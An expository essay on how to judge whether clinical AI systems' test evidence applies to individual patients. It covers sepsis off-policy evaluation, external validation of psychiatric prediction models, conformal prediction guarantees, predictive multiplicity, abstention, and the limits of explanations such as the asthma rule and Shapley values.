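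Researchers have partial remedies. They often soften the AI's policy by assuming that it occasionally chooses something other than its recommendation. This keeps more patients in the calculation, but the score describes a slightly different policy from the one a hospital would use. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) records the effective sample size when comparing models, to avoid choosing one with a high but unstable score. Researchers can also predict outcomes with a fitted model instead of weighting patients. Lee et al. point out that the effective sample size does not directly measure how reliable these predictions are, but the predictions still depend on how well the data cover the treatments in question. Methods that combine weighting with prediction still have some of the weighting problem, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*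 (2021) explains.

### A good average and worse results in complex cases

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a newer sepsis system with weighted importance sampling and broke the result down by type of patient. For each new patient, the system finds 100 similar cases in past records. It groups these by which of twelve combinations of fluids and vasopressors the patients received, and recommends the combination with the lowest death rate.

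The researchers scored the recommendations on 6,928 patients whose records were not used in training. The scoring added 15 points if a patient left hospital alive and subtracted 15 if the patient died, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure during the stay. They softened the AI's policy and capped the largest 0.1% of the weights so that a few patients would not dominate the result.

Overall, the AI's policy scored a statistically significant 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Survival and death are 30 points apart, so if the difference came entirely from deaths, it would mean roughly 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients. That would be an extraordinary gain from adjusting fluids and vasopressors. Some of it probably reflects differences between patients that the records don't capture, so the figure is a poor forecast of lives saved.

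The researchers then looked at four overlapping groups of complex cases.

| Patients with | Number | AI's score minus doctors' (95% confidence interval) | Change in that gap, compared with other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00, significant |
| Plausible treatments that differed widely | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83, significant |
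| Many plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78, not significant |
| A high organ-failure score | 1,819 | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14, not significant |

The AI's advantage over doctors was significantly smaller in the groups with abnormal results and with widely differing treatments than among other patients, but it did not score significantly below the doctors in any group. Sivaraman and colleagues report "significantly worse performance in complex cases", meaning worse than in other cases. For patients with abnormal results in many systems, the data lean towards the AI being worse than the doctors but do not rule out that it is better. Sepsis experts' ratings of six complex cases, collected for an experiment with physicians in the same paper, also lean towards the AI being worse.

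High organ-failure scores alone did not reduce the AI's estimated advantage, so a label warning that it was "less reliable in very sick patients" would have missed the problem. The system was also worst at predicting deaths in this group. It gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 68% of the time, compared with 74% overall. Yet its estimated advantage persisted in this group and disappeared in groups where it predicted deaths more accurately. A vendor's figures on how well a model predicts death are therefore a poor guide to which patients' treatment should follow its advice.

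### Why the estimate is weakest for unusual patients

Small numbers are part of the reason. The group with many plausible treatments contained 16% of the patients, and doctors and the AI agreed less often about them. They made the same choice about vasopressors 74.6% of the time in this group and 90.5% overall. Because the weights multiply, this difference grows with every decision. If agreement at each decision were independent, the two would agree on ten vasopressor decisions in a row for 37% of all patients but only 5% of this group, leaving about 2,550 patients for the overall estimate and about 60 for the group. These are only rough estimates of the loss, because real agreement probably clusters in certain patients and softening the policy retains some patients whose doctors disagreed with the AI.

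The weights are also less trustworthy for patients who resemble few others in the records. Researchers calculate a weight from the probability that doctors would choose each treatment, which they have to estimate from similar patients. With few similar patients, the estimate is more likely to be wrong. If doctors would choose a treatment 10% of the time and the estimate is 5%, the patient's weight is twice what it should be. The same error at three decisions makes the weight eight times what it should be.

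Doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment can mislead a model that learns from old records, and they can also distort these scores. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, advises treating most outputs of such models as hypotheses to test. That seems right for patients with complex illness, for whom doctors' unrecorded judgement probably matters most.

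An obviously bad policy can even score well. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of an AI that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat them, so these patients' records rarely match the AI's choice and their weights fall towards zero. Most deaths occur among these patients, so the estimate largely leaves out the deaths and the policy appears excellent.

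The recommendations can go wrong for a similar reason, as critics of the AI Clinician feared. Suppose 20% of patients like this one die whatever the treatment. If only three of the 100 similar patients received a particular drug combination, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three survived. The combination would then have an observed death rate of zero and could rank first. Developers can require a minimum number of cases before the software recommends a treatment, but the minimum has to be high enough to make such luck unlikely.

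### From one trial or hospital to another

Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped to train IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments in the 2010s. Its recommendations therefore reflected that centre's preferences as well as published research. When hospitals elsewhere compared its advice with their own doctors' decisions, agreement varied between countries and types of cancer. Disagreement doesn't show whether Watson or the doctors were wrong, but the best choice at a wealthy New York hospital may be a drug that another country's health service doesn't provide.

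External validation means testing a system on patients from places or times not used to build it. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, did this with unusually comparable data from five randomised trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Their models predicted which of 1,513 patients would be in remission after four weeks, using 217 items such as symptoms, psychiatric history and blood results. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

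| Patients used to test the model | Average balanced accuracy | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build it | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after learning from the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Chekroud and colleagues describe the models as highly accurate within their own trial, but this is true only of the 0.72 accuracy measured on patients the models had already seen. Accuracy fell by 0.12 on new patients from the same trial, and by only another 0.06 on patients from a different trial. So most of the fall came from overfitting, which means that the models had learned coincidences in the data. A buyer who sees a single accuracy figure should ask which row of this table it corresponds to.

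The researchers suggest several reasons for the remaining fall, including differences between patients. The trials covered teenagers, older adults, people with long-standing illness and people in their first episode. Remission rates ranged from 24% among the older adults to 47% among the first-episode patients.

### Did the models use too many predictors?

*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. If a model has 217 items to choose from and a limited number of patients, some irrelevant items will match remission by coincidence, and the model will learn from them.

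To test this, they pooled 18 trials and divided the patients at random, so that differences between trials could not explain a poor result. A model with 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or placebo) had a balanced accuracy of 0.58. When they added 184 columns of meaningless simulated data, balanced accuracy fell to 0.54, the same as in the earlier study. Adding 104 such columns to another type of model lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.61 to 0.53. Irrelevant predictors can therefore produce near-chance accuracy even when all the patients come from the same pool.

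This is a good argument that differences between trials need not be the cause, but it doesn't rule them out. For the first type of model, all five of the earlier study's results fell within the range the researchers expected with or without the meaningless data, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right. The researchers also chose the 33 predictors partly because they had shown promise in preliminary analyses, which may have made the smaller model look better than it would on entirely new data. Some of the smaller model's success may also be trivial, since patients whose symptoms are already close to the remission threshold are more likely to cross it.

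In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) built one model from 594 people with established schizophrenia and another from 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, using 91 predictors in each. They then tested each model on the other group. The first model predicted remission at three months with a balanced accuracy of 63.5%, and the second with 65.7%.

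The first-episode model transferred better than the pooled models of Chekroud and colleagues, even though it had fewer patients per predictor (about 3.5, compared with 4.8 to 6.5). The ratio of patients to predictors therefore can't be all that mattered. The reply still holds in a narrower form, as an objection to uninformative predictors. Coutts and colleagues may have had more informative ones, such as tests of memory and mental speed. They also predicted a later outcome, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. And their success depended on the definition of improvement, since models that predicted a 25% reduction in symptoms failed when tested on the other group.

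Even with better transfer, these predictions aren't good enough to guide treatment. Hieronymus and colleagues reached 0.68 on three trials that their models had not seen, and call their results far from clinically useful. Suppose 35 of 100 patients will go into remission, and a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 65% each. It correctly identifies about 23 of the 35, but also predicts remission for about 23 of the other 65, so half of its predictions of remission are wrong. Choosing a drug is even harder, because it requires predicting how the same patient would do on each alternative.

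A model can also rank patients fairly well in a new group but give them the wrong probabilities. In the study by Coutts and colleagues, 30.5% of the people with established schizophrenia went into remission, compared with 67.8% of those in a first episode. The model built from the patients with established illness overestimated the risk of non-remission in the first-episode patients. Coutts and colleagues suggest that a doctor might start clozapine, a drug for treatment-resistant illness, earlier in a patient who seems unlikely to respond to the usual drugs. With uncorrected probabilities, some first-episode patients might receive clozapine without needing it.

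### Differences between demographic groups

The averages in that study also hid differences between groups. The model for established schizophrenia had a balanced accuracy of 71.0% for men and 63.3% for women, who made up only 27% of the patients it learned from. The first-episode model reached 75.0% for the 62 patients taking haloperidol but only 53.5%, close to guessing, for the 65 taking quetiapine. The very small p-values that Coutts and colleagues report probably overstate the certainty, because they come from 100 test rounds that reused the same patients.

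Other comparisons found no clear difference. For established schizophrenia, the remission model's accuracy was 69.5% for white patients and 66.7% for non-white patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the researchers combined Black, Asian and other patients into one category because there were too few to analyse separately, so the result is weak evidence about the model's accuracy for any one of these groups.

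Researchers can test a language model by holding the medical facts constant and changing only the description of the patient. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gave six models 150 questions from a set based on the US medical licensing exam. Each question was asked without an added description and with each of six opening phrases that described the patient as male or female and as white, Black or Hispanic. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. The most stable model, MedGemma 27B, changed its answer 16.0% of the time.

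Random variation could account for nearly all of the reported changes, so they do not show that race or sex altered a fifth of the answers. Each comparison used a single baseline answer, and even a model that gives its usual answer nine times out of ten can give different answers 18% of the time when asked the same question twice.

If a question didn't already begin with the patient's age, the opening phrase also described the patient as 45, even when the case was about a newborn. Some answers may have changed because the question no longer made sense. Sex can also be a good reason for different advice, since a man with a bladder infection usually needs a longer course of antibiotics than a woman does. And many exam questions are not about treatment.

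Purkayastha and colleagues also counted 3,128 signs of stereotyping in the models' explanations. A language model identified these signs, clinicians did not check them, and 62% fell into a broad "other" category. The researchers present the work as safety screening.

A more convincing test would ask the same question many times with each patient description and compare, for example, Black and white men of the same age. It would check whether the advice differed more between descriptions than between repeated attempts with the same description, and whether it shifted consistently in one direction, such as weaker pain relief for one group. Such a shift could harm patients even if it affected only 2% of answers, while much larger random variation would make the system unreliable for everyone without singling out any group.

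## Checking whether the evidence covers a particular patient

Five checks can help a doctor or hospital committee decide whether a system's test results apply to a particular patient. They cover what the system is intended for, how it performed on similar patients, how much the patient differs from those in the training data, how much uncertainty the system reports, and how much its advice changes when the input changes slightly.

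Suppose a hospital is considering an opaque system that recommends antibiotics. The system errs in 8% of patients overall, but in 30% of patients with poor kidney function, who make up 5% of the total. Its error rate for the other 95% is about 6.8%. The vendor has told the hospital only the overall error rate. In this version of her case, the woman with the bladder infection has poor kidney function.

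### Intended use and exclusions

The vendor should state which patients, conditions and settings the system is and is not for. If the statement excludes patients with poor kidney function, a doctor treating such a patient has no reason to check the evidence further.

A statement that doesn't mention kidneys is harder to interpret. "Adults with a urinary infection" appears to include this woman, even if the developers dropped every patient with an abnormal kidney test when they prepared their data. The committee should therefore ask how the developers chose the records as well as what the product is for. Some reporting standards already call for this. MINIMAR, for example, asks developers to describe the training population, the target population and the method of testing. But *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that such standards specify what developers should report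 without setting a result that a system has to reach.

Doctors who type a case into a general chatbot usually have no list of included patients to consult, so they rely more on the other checks.

### Results for similar patients

The committee asks for the results by kidney function. The vendor tested the system on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 had poor kidney function. The system made 80 errors, 15 of them in those 50 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the group's error rate runs from about 19% to 44%, and even the lower end is nearly three times the rate for everyone else. The committee therefore has good evidence that the system is worse for these patients, but can't tell how much worse. To narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side, the vendor would need roughly 320 such patients. Because they make up 5% of the total, the vendor would have to test about 6,500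 people unless it recruited a higher proportion of patients with poor kidney function.

Even if the system had made no errors in the 50 patients, its true error rate in the group could still be about 6%, because a system with that rate has a 4.5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) of getting all 50 right. With only ten patients, a system with a true error rate of 30% has a 15% chance of making at most one error.

Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a useful rule for such results. The committee sets a limit in advance. A system passes if the whole confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the limit, fails if the whole interval is on the other side, and is otherwise "inconclusive". If the limit is an error rate of 10%, a system with 15 errors in 50 fails and one with no errors in 50 passes. Three errors in 50 is inconclusive, because the interval runs from about 2% to 16%. For groups of fewer than 30 patients,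 their software reports the result but gives no verdict. A vendor who reports "no significant difference between groups" may have only an inconclusive result.

The committee should also choose the groups in advance, on medical grounds. If it checks 40 small groups, a few will probably show poor results by chance.

Choosing the right group for one patient is even harder. The test may include 50 patients with poor kidney function, 12 who also have diabetes, and one who also takes the same medicines as this woman. Patients in the narrower groups are more like her, but there are too few of them to give a reliable error rate. The hospital also needs separate figures for each group before it can consider the ethical question of whether it may accept more errors in one group to have fewer in another.

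### Distance from the training data

Software can also compare a patient directly with the training population. The simplest method subtracts the training average from each measurement and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. If kidney function averaged 90 in the training population with a standard deviation of 15, a patient with a value of 30 is four standard deviations below average, and the software can display a warning. Better methods also check for unusual combinations. Many patients are 25 years old and many take a drug for dementia, but a 25-year-old taking such a drug should prompt a warning.

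*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) reports that these detectors often fail to flag atypical inputs, including in medical records. A warning is still a good reason to stop and think, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the patient is typical.

A patient's distance from the data is an imperfect guide to whether the evidence applies to her. She may be unusual in ways that don't matter for treatment, such as being exceptionally tall. Another patient may look typical because the record omits what makes her different, such as a pregnancy that nobody has entered. The software can also obscure the distance. The sepsis system that Sivaraman and colleagues tested, for example, always finds 100 "similar" past patients, however little they resemble the new one, so a doctor needs to see how similar they are. With a commercial language model, the doctor usually can't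 measure the distance because the maker doesn't publish the training text.

### The system's own uncertainty

Many systems can attach a confidence score to their output, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that the system is right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a method for turning such outputs into ranges or shortlists with a known success rate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells a patient how far a drug will lower her blood pressure. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

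1. The developers set aside 99 past patients whom the system didn't learn from, called the calibration set.
2. For each of them, they record how far the system's prediction was from the actual fall in blood pressure.
3. They sort the 99 misses by size and take the 90th smallest, which is, say, 6 mmHg.
4. For a new patient, they report the prediction plus or minus 6. If the system predicts a fall of 12, the range is 6 to 18.

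If the new patient comes from the same mix of patients as the 99, and all 100 misses are ranked from smallest to largest, hers is equally likely to take any place. The range is right if her miss is among the 90 smallest, so it has a 90% chance of being right. This success rate is called coverage. The argument doesn't depend on how the system works, which makes the method attractive for opaque systems.

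When the output is a choice, the method produces a shortlist, such as "nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim", and a longer shortlist indicates more uncertainty. However, the developers need to know the right answer for every patient in the calibration set, and for treatments they may know only what specialists chose. The method then guarantees only that the shortlist contains the specialists' choice for 90% of patients.

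The guarantee is also an average over patients. Overall coverage of 90% can consist of 40% for the 5% of patients with poor kidney function and 92.6% for everyone else. Coverage for that 5% could even be 0% if it were 94.7% for the rest. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports a similar pattern in photographs of skin conditions. Coverage was above the target for harmless moles, which are common, and below it for melanoma.

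The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital usually calibrates a system once and then uses it on many patients. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated a system that classifies images of colon tissue. With ten images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. The problem disappeared with 200 images. The 19% is close to the expected 20% (0.85¹⁰). With ten cases and a 90% target, the method uses the largest of the ten misses, so coverage falls below 85% when all ten cases come from the easiest 85%.

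Finally, the new patients have to come from the same mix as the calibration patients. Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage fell short on tissue images from hospitals that had not supplied training data, but recovered when they recalibrated the system with 1,000 of those images.

### Why no method can guarantee every individual

Patients would prefer a guarantee that the range has a 90% chance of being right for them individually, whatever their age, kidney function and history. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) adapted a result by Lei and Wasserman to prove that no method can provide this without making assumptions about the data or giving uselessly wide answers. Without those assumptions, a range for blood pressure would have to be infinitely wide at least 90% of the time. In a choice among ten antibiotics, each would have to be on the shortlist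 at least 90% of the time, so the average shortlist would contain at least nine.

The theorem applies to patients whose exact combination of characteristics has essentially no chance of occurring twice. That includes nearly everyone once the record contains finely measured values such as blood results. Doctors and statisticians normally assume that people who are nearly alike respond in nearly the same way. Without that assumption, any response by the new patient would be consistent with the past data.

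Predictions for individuals can still be useful despite the theorem, because the assumption is often reasonable. But someone has to defend the assumption on medical grounds, because calibration can't replace it.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, which in this example would be 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least 5% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges wide enough to be right for 99.5% of all patients. Even if the remaining 0.5% all belong to a single group of 5%, the ranges are still right for 90% of that group. The researchers proved that essentially no method can do better, so the ranges would need to be about that wide. The guarantee is so demanding because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common except that the system fails for them.

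If the committee names the groups in advance, developers can calibrate the system for each one. For patients with poor kidney function, they would use only past patients with poor kidney function, which guarantees 90% coverage on average within that group. Vovk describes a method for groups that don't overlap, and *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups, such as women, people over 80 and people with poor kidney function.

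Ranges with these guarantees can be considerably wider than necessary. In one version of the method by Gibbs and colleagues, a group's coverage can exceed the target by up to the number of groups divided by the number of calibration patients expected in that group. With five groups and about 50 calibration patients with poor kidney function, coverage for those patients could be up to ten percentage points above the target. The guarantee is also only an average within the group, so coverage may be much lower for the few patients on dialysis.

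Small groups are a particular problem, as Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, a study forecasting the progression of Alzheimer's disease. They compared shared ranges, calibrated on everyone, with ranges calibrated separately for each group. They report that high-risk groups had too little coverage in 57 of 68 comparisons, and in their summary they attribute this to the shared ranges. But the count seems to include failures of either method. In their detailed results for one set of patients and one forecasting model, the shared ranges fell more than a percentage point short in only 6 of 18 comparisons.

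Separate calibration often did worse. For people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, the shared ranges covered 95.6% of visits and the separate ranges only 57.8%, against a target of 95%. With very few patients, the most developers can do without making the range infinite is to set its width by the largest miss they have seen. With *n* patients, this gives coverage of *n*/(*n* + 1), so nine patients give 90%, and a target of 95% requires at least 19. Zhong and colleagues raised the 57.8% to 93.3%, mainly by pooling more patients for calibration and never making a group's range narrower than the shared one.

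Researchers are still looking for ways around the theorem. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), for example, proposes a method that doesn't require naming the sensitive characteristics first. It also warns that better coverage of subgroups often comes with longer shortlists, which can make decisions harder.

### Equally accurate systems that disagree

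If two equally accurate systems each err in 80 of 1,000 patients, but in different patients, they disagree about 160 of the 1,000. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. In an example on predicting reoffending, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but made a different prediction for more than 17% of people.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in medical images in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. For each of 20 combinations of a dataset and a type of neural network, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of part of the network. Nearly all the copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but the share of images on which they didn't all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood cell images to 50% for one set of breast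 ultrasounds.

These figures overstate how often any two copies disagree, because they include every case in which even one of the 50 copies differed from the rest. They also concern diagnosis, but the same disagreement can occur whenever a model learns from limited data, and treatment data are often sparser. If a different random start would change a patient's recommendation, the doctor can't justify it by the system's overall accuracy, because an equally accurate copy would have recommended something else.

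Disagreement among the copies is a stronger reason to doubt a recommendation than agreement is to trust it. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that every copy classified wrongly. Similarly, if the training data contained few patients with poor kidney function, 50 copies could all recommend the same wrong antibiotic for such a patient.

### Withholding a recommendation

Developers can make a system abstain, or withhold its recommendation, when the evidence is weak. The system might abstain when its confidence score is low or when several copies of the model disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues found that combining copies and abstaining when too few agreed made the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable.

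Some developers use conformal prediction for this purpose, accepting an output only if the shortlist contains a single option. Mehrtens and colleagues explain why this is a mistake. Suppose the options are "treat" and "don't treat". One system gives a single correct answer for 80% of patients, a single wrong answer for 10%, and both options for the rest. Another gives both options for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the rest. Both have 90% coverage, but the second is wrong every time it gives a single answer. Mehrtens and colleagues instead recommend selective classification, in which developers use calibration data to find a confidence threshold above which the system is, with high probability, accurate enough.

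This still controls only the average error rate. Suppose the antibiotic system abstains for 100 of the 1,000 patients, and these include 32 of the 80 errors. The error rate among patients who get a recommendation falls from 8% to 5.3% (48 of 900). But the system may have high confidence scores for most patients with poor kidney function, even when it is wrong. If it abstains for only ten of these 50 patients, including three of the errors, it still errs for 12 of the other 40, or 30%. The committee should ask for each group's error rate after abstention and the share of the group that gets no recommendation.

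### Small changes to the input

Doctors can partly carry out the last check themselves. They can enter the same case with the kidney result in different units, or the symptoms in a different order, and see whether the recommendation changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues measure this as the share of patients whose result flips when the same facts are recorded differently, and suggest a limit of 5%.

They also measure how many results change when a hospital moves the threshold for action. If a system recommends treatment above a risk of 50%, patients at 49% and 51% get opposite advice although their risks are almost the same. The doctor should see the estimated risk as well as the advice.

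A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. On records of 99,492 hospital patients with diabetes, small random changes to the input flipped only 0.04% of a model's results. But moving the threshold flipped up to 49.1%, and the model's accuracy varied widely between demographic groups. The 49.1% comes from trying thresholds from 10% to 90%, a wider range than most hospitals would consider. The 0.04% may be too favourable, because random changes are not the same as real differences in how hospitals record data.

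The system's advice should also change when an important fact changes. If the doctor changes the woman's recorded kidney function from normal to very poor, the system should stop recommending nitrofurantoin. Stability alone is not enough, since a system that recommended nitrofurantoin to everyone would be stable.

Purkayastha and colleagues ran a similar test, asking their six language models to make the smallest realistic change to an exam case that would make a specified different answer correct. In one successful attempt, a model doubled the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. The test was hard because the researchers always chose the first other answer listed as the target, and sometimes no small change could make it correct. Even so, the most accurate model answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly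 but succeeded in only 63.3% of these attempts, so exam scores may overstate how well a model can identify which facts matter.

### Drug trials exclude patients too

Doctors could object that these checks hold AI to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. Drug trials often exclude pregnant women, very old people and patients with several illnesses, but doctors prescribe the drugs to these patients every day. The theorem about individuals also applies to trial data.

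Doctors can't avoid extrapolating, as the objection says, but when they extrapolate from a drug trial, they usually have support that an opaque system's test results lack. They often know how the drug works. For example, nitrofurantoin treats bladder infections because the kidneys pass it into the urine. If the kidneys work poorly, less of the drug reaches the urine and more stays in the blood, so doctors can predict that it will work less well and cause more side effects. They can't make a similar prediction about an opaque system, whose advice for such patients might be too cautious, too risky or sound.

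A drug is the same substance in every hospital, but how well software performs depends on how each hospital records its data. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth. When tested on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, it scored only 0.60 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Refitting the model to local data raised the score to 0.75.

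Experience with a drug also accumulates, because many doctors give it to patients whom the trials excluded and can report harms under the drug's name. An AI system's errors, however, are spread over many drugs and conditions, and a new version may replace the system before anyone notices a pattern.

Doctors' extrapolations can still go badly wrong. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths. In a large trial, two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. A system with good results in several hundred patients with poor kidney function may therefore deserve more trust than a doctor's reasoning about how a drug should work.

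When the system's evidence is thin, a doctor can rely instead on independent evidence for the recommended drug, if that evidence is good. Accepting a recommendation for a known drug involves two extrapolations, one about the drug and one about the system, and he can often check the first without relying on the second. The prescribing information for nitrofurantoin, for example, includes a warning against giving it to patients with poor kidney function. But if the system recommends an unusual dose of a vasopressor that no guideline supports, its record is the only evidence he has.

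### Follow, use as one input, or set aside

A doctor can follow a recommendation, after the usual checks such as for allergies, if every row of the table below falls in the first column. A single row in the last column is enough reason to set the recommendation aside and decide as he would have without the system. Otherwise, he can form his own view and use the recommendation as one input, a prompt to look for something he has missed.

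With a limit of 10%, the woman's case falls in the last column because the whole interval for her group, 19% to 44%, is above the limit. The system might still be useful for a patient with healthy kidneys.

| Check | Follow | Use as one input | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Includes this patient, and the developers kept such patients in their data | Unclear about such patients | Excludes this patient |
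| Results for similar patients | Whole confidence interval below the limit | Interval includes the limit, or fewer than 30 such patients | Whole interval above the limit |
| Distance from the training data | No warning, and the doctor knows of no relevant difference | Unusual in a way that probably doesn't affect treatment | Unusual in a way that affects which treatment is right |
| The system's uncertainty | One clear option, with error rates checked in the patient's group | Several options, or error rates known only on average | The system abstains, or lists nearly every option |
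| Changes to the input | Advice changes only when an important fact changes | Trivial changes switch the advice between acceptable options | Trivial changes produce harmful advice, or important facts make no difference |
| Independent evidence for the treatment | Supports it for patients like this one | Indirect or missing | Contradicts it |

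## What explanation methods show and what they miss

A doctor can run all of these checks without knowing how the system works. An explanation could also expose a fault in the system or give the doctor grounds to challenge a particular recommendation. The best-known case of an exposed fault comes from pneumonia research in the 1990s.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. In one set of patients, they gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler formula. The researchers still decided against using the networks on real patients, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and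 colleagues, 2015) describes their reasons.

A less accurate method in the same project produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

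The rule correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but a hospital that used it to send patients with asthma home would withhold the treatment that had kept such patients alive. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says that a model with the same pattern is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the pattern too. The researchers knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, a network might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk, and nobody would notice. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but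 they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 of the project's patients with a more flexible interpretable model. It adds up a separate score for each fact about the patient and for a few pairs of facts:

log-odds of death = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) + …

Each *f* is a curve or a coloured chart that a doctor can inspect. The model had 56 of these terms and was slightly more accurate than the two opaque methods in the comparison, random forests and boosted trees. The comparison didn't include a new neural network.

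This model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but an expert can edit the asthma term directly and leave the other terms unchanged. Suppose a patient's total score is −2.7, which corresponds to a 6% risk of death, and asthma contributes −0.5 of it. Deleting the asthma term raises the score to −2.2, or a 10% risk. Changing the term to +0.5 instead raises the risk to 15%. The expert has to choose the right value from medical knowledge, because the data contain little about what happens to patients with asthma who don't get intensive care.

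In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because the records listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, whose rate was normal or unmeasured.

Someone still has to recognise a pattern as wrong. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, and they might not have questioned an equally harmful rule that matched their expectations. Larger models are also harder to read. For a second model, which used nearly 4,000 facts about each patient, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

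### Feature attribution

Most opaque systems have no separate terms to inspect, so developers use post-hoc explanations, which another method produces after the system has given its output. Feature attribution estimates how much each fact about a patient moved the output from the average. The best-known method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among its players.

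The idea is to reveal the facts about the patient one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average the changes over every possible order. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula, which for *n* facts is:

*φ*ⱼ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is a set of facts that doesn't include fact *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the average output for patients who share the facts in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *j*.

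Suppose a system warns against a drug if the patient is allergic to it or has poor kidney function. Half of patients have the allergy and half have poor kidney function, independently, so 75% of patients get a warning. One patient has the allergy but healthy kidneys, and gets a warning.

| Order | Change from the allergy | Change from healthy kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy first | 75% to 100%: +25 | 100% to 100%: 0 |
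| Kidneys first | 50% to 100%: +50 | 75% to 50%: −25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +37.5 | −12.5 |

The two values add up to 25, the difference between this patient's output (100%) and the average (75%).

The arithmetic is correct, but a doctor could easily misread the −12.5 as a reason to doubt the warning. A patient with this allergy would get the warning whatever the state of her kidneys. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can credit a fact that is irrelevant to a prediction, and even rank it above a relevant one. The values describe a difference from the average patient, so a doctor can't use them to learn which facts were enough to produce the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already advised against using them except in narrow settings where they have a clear meaning.

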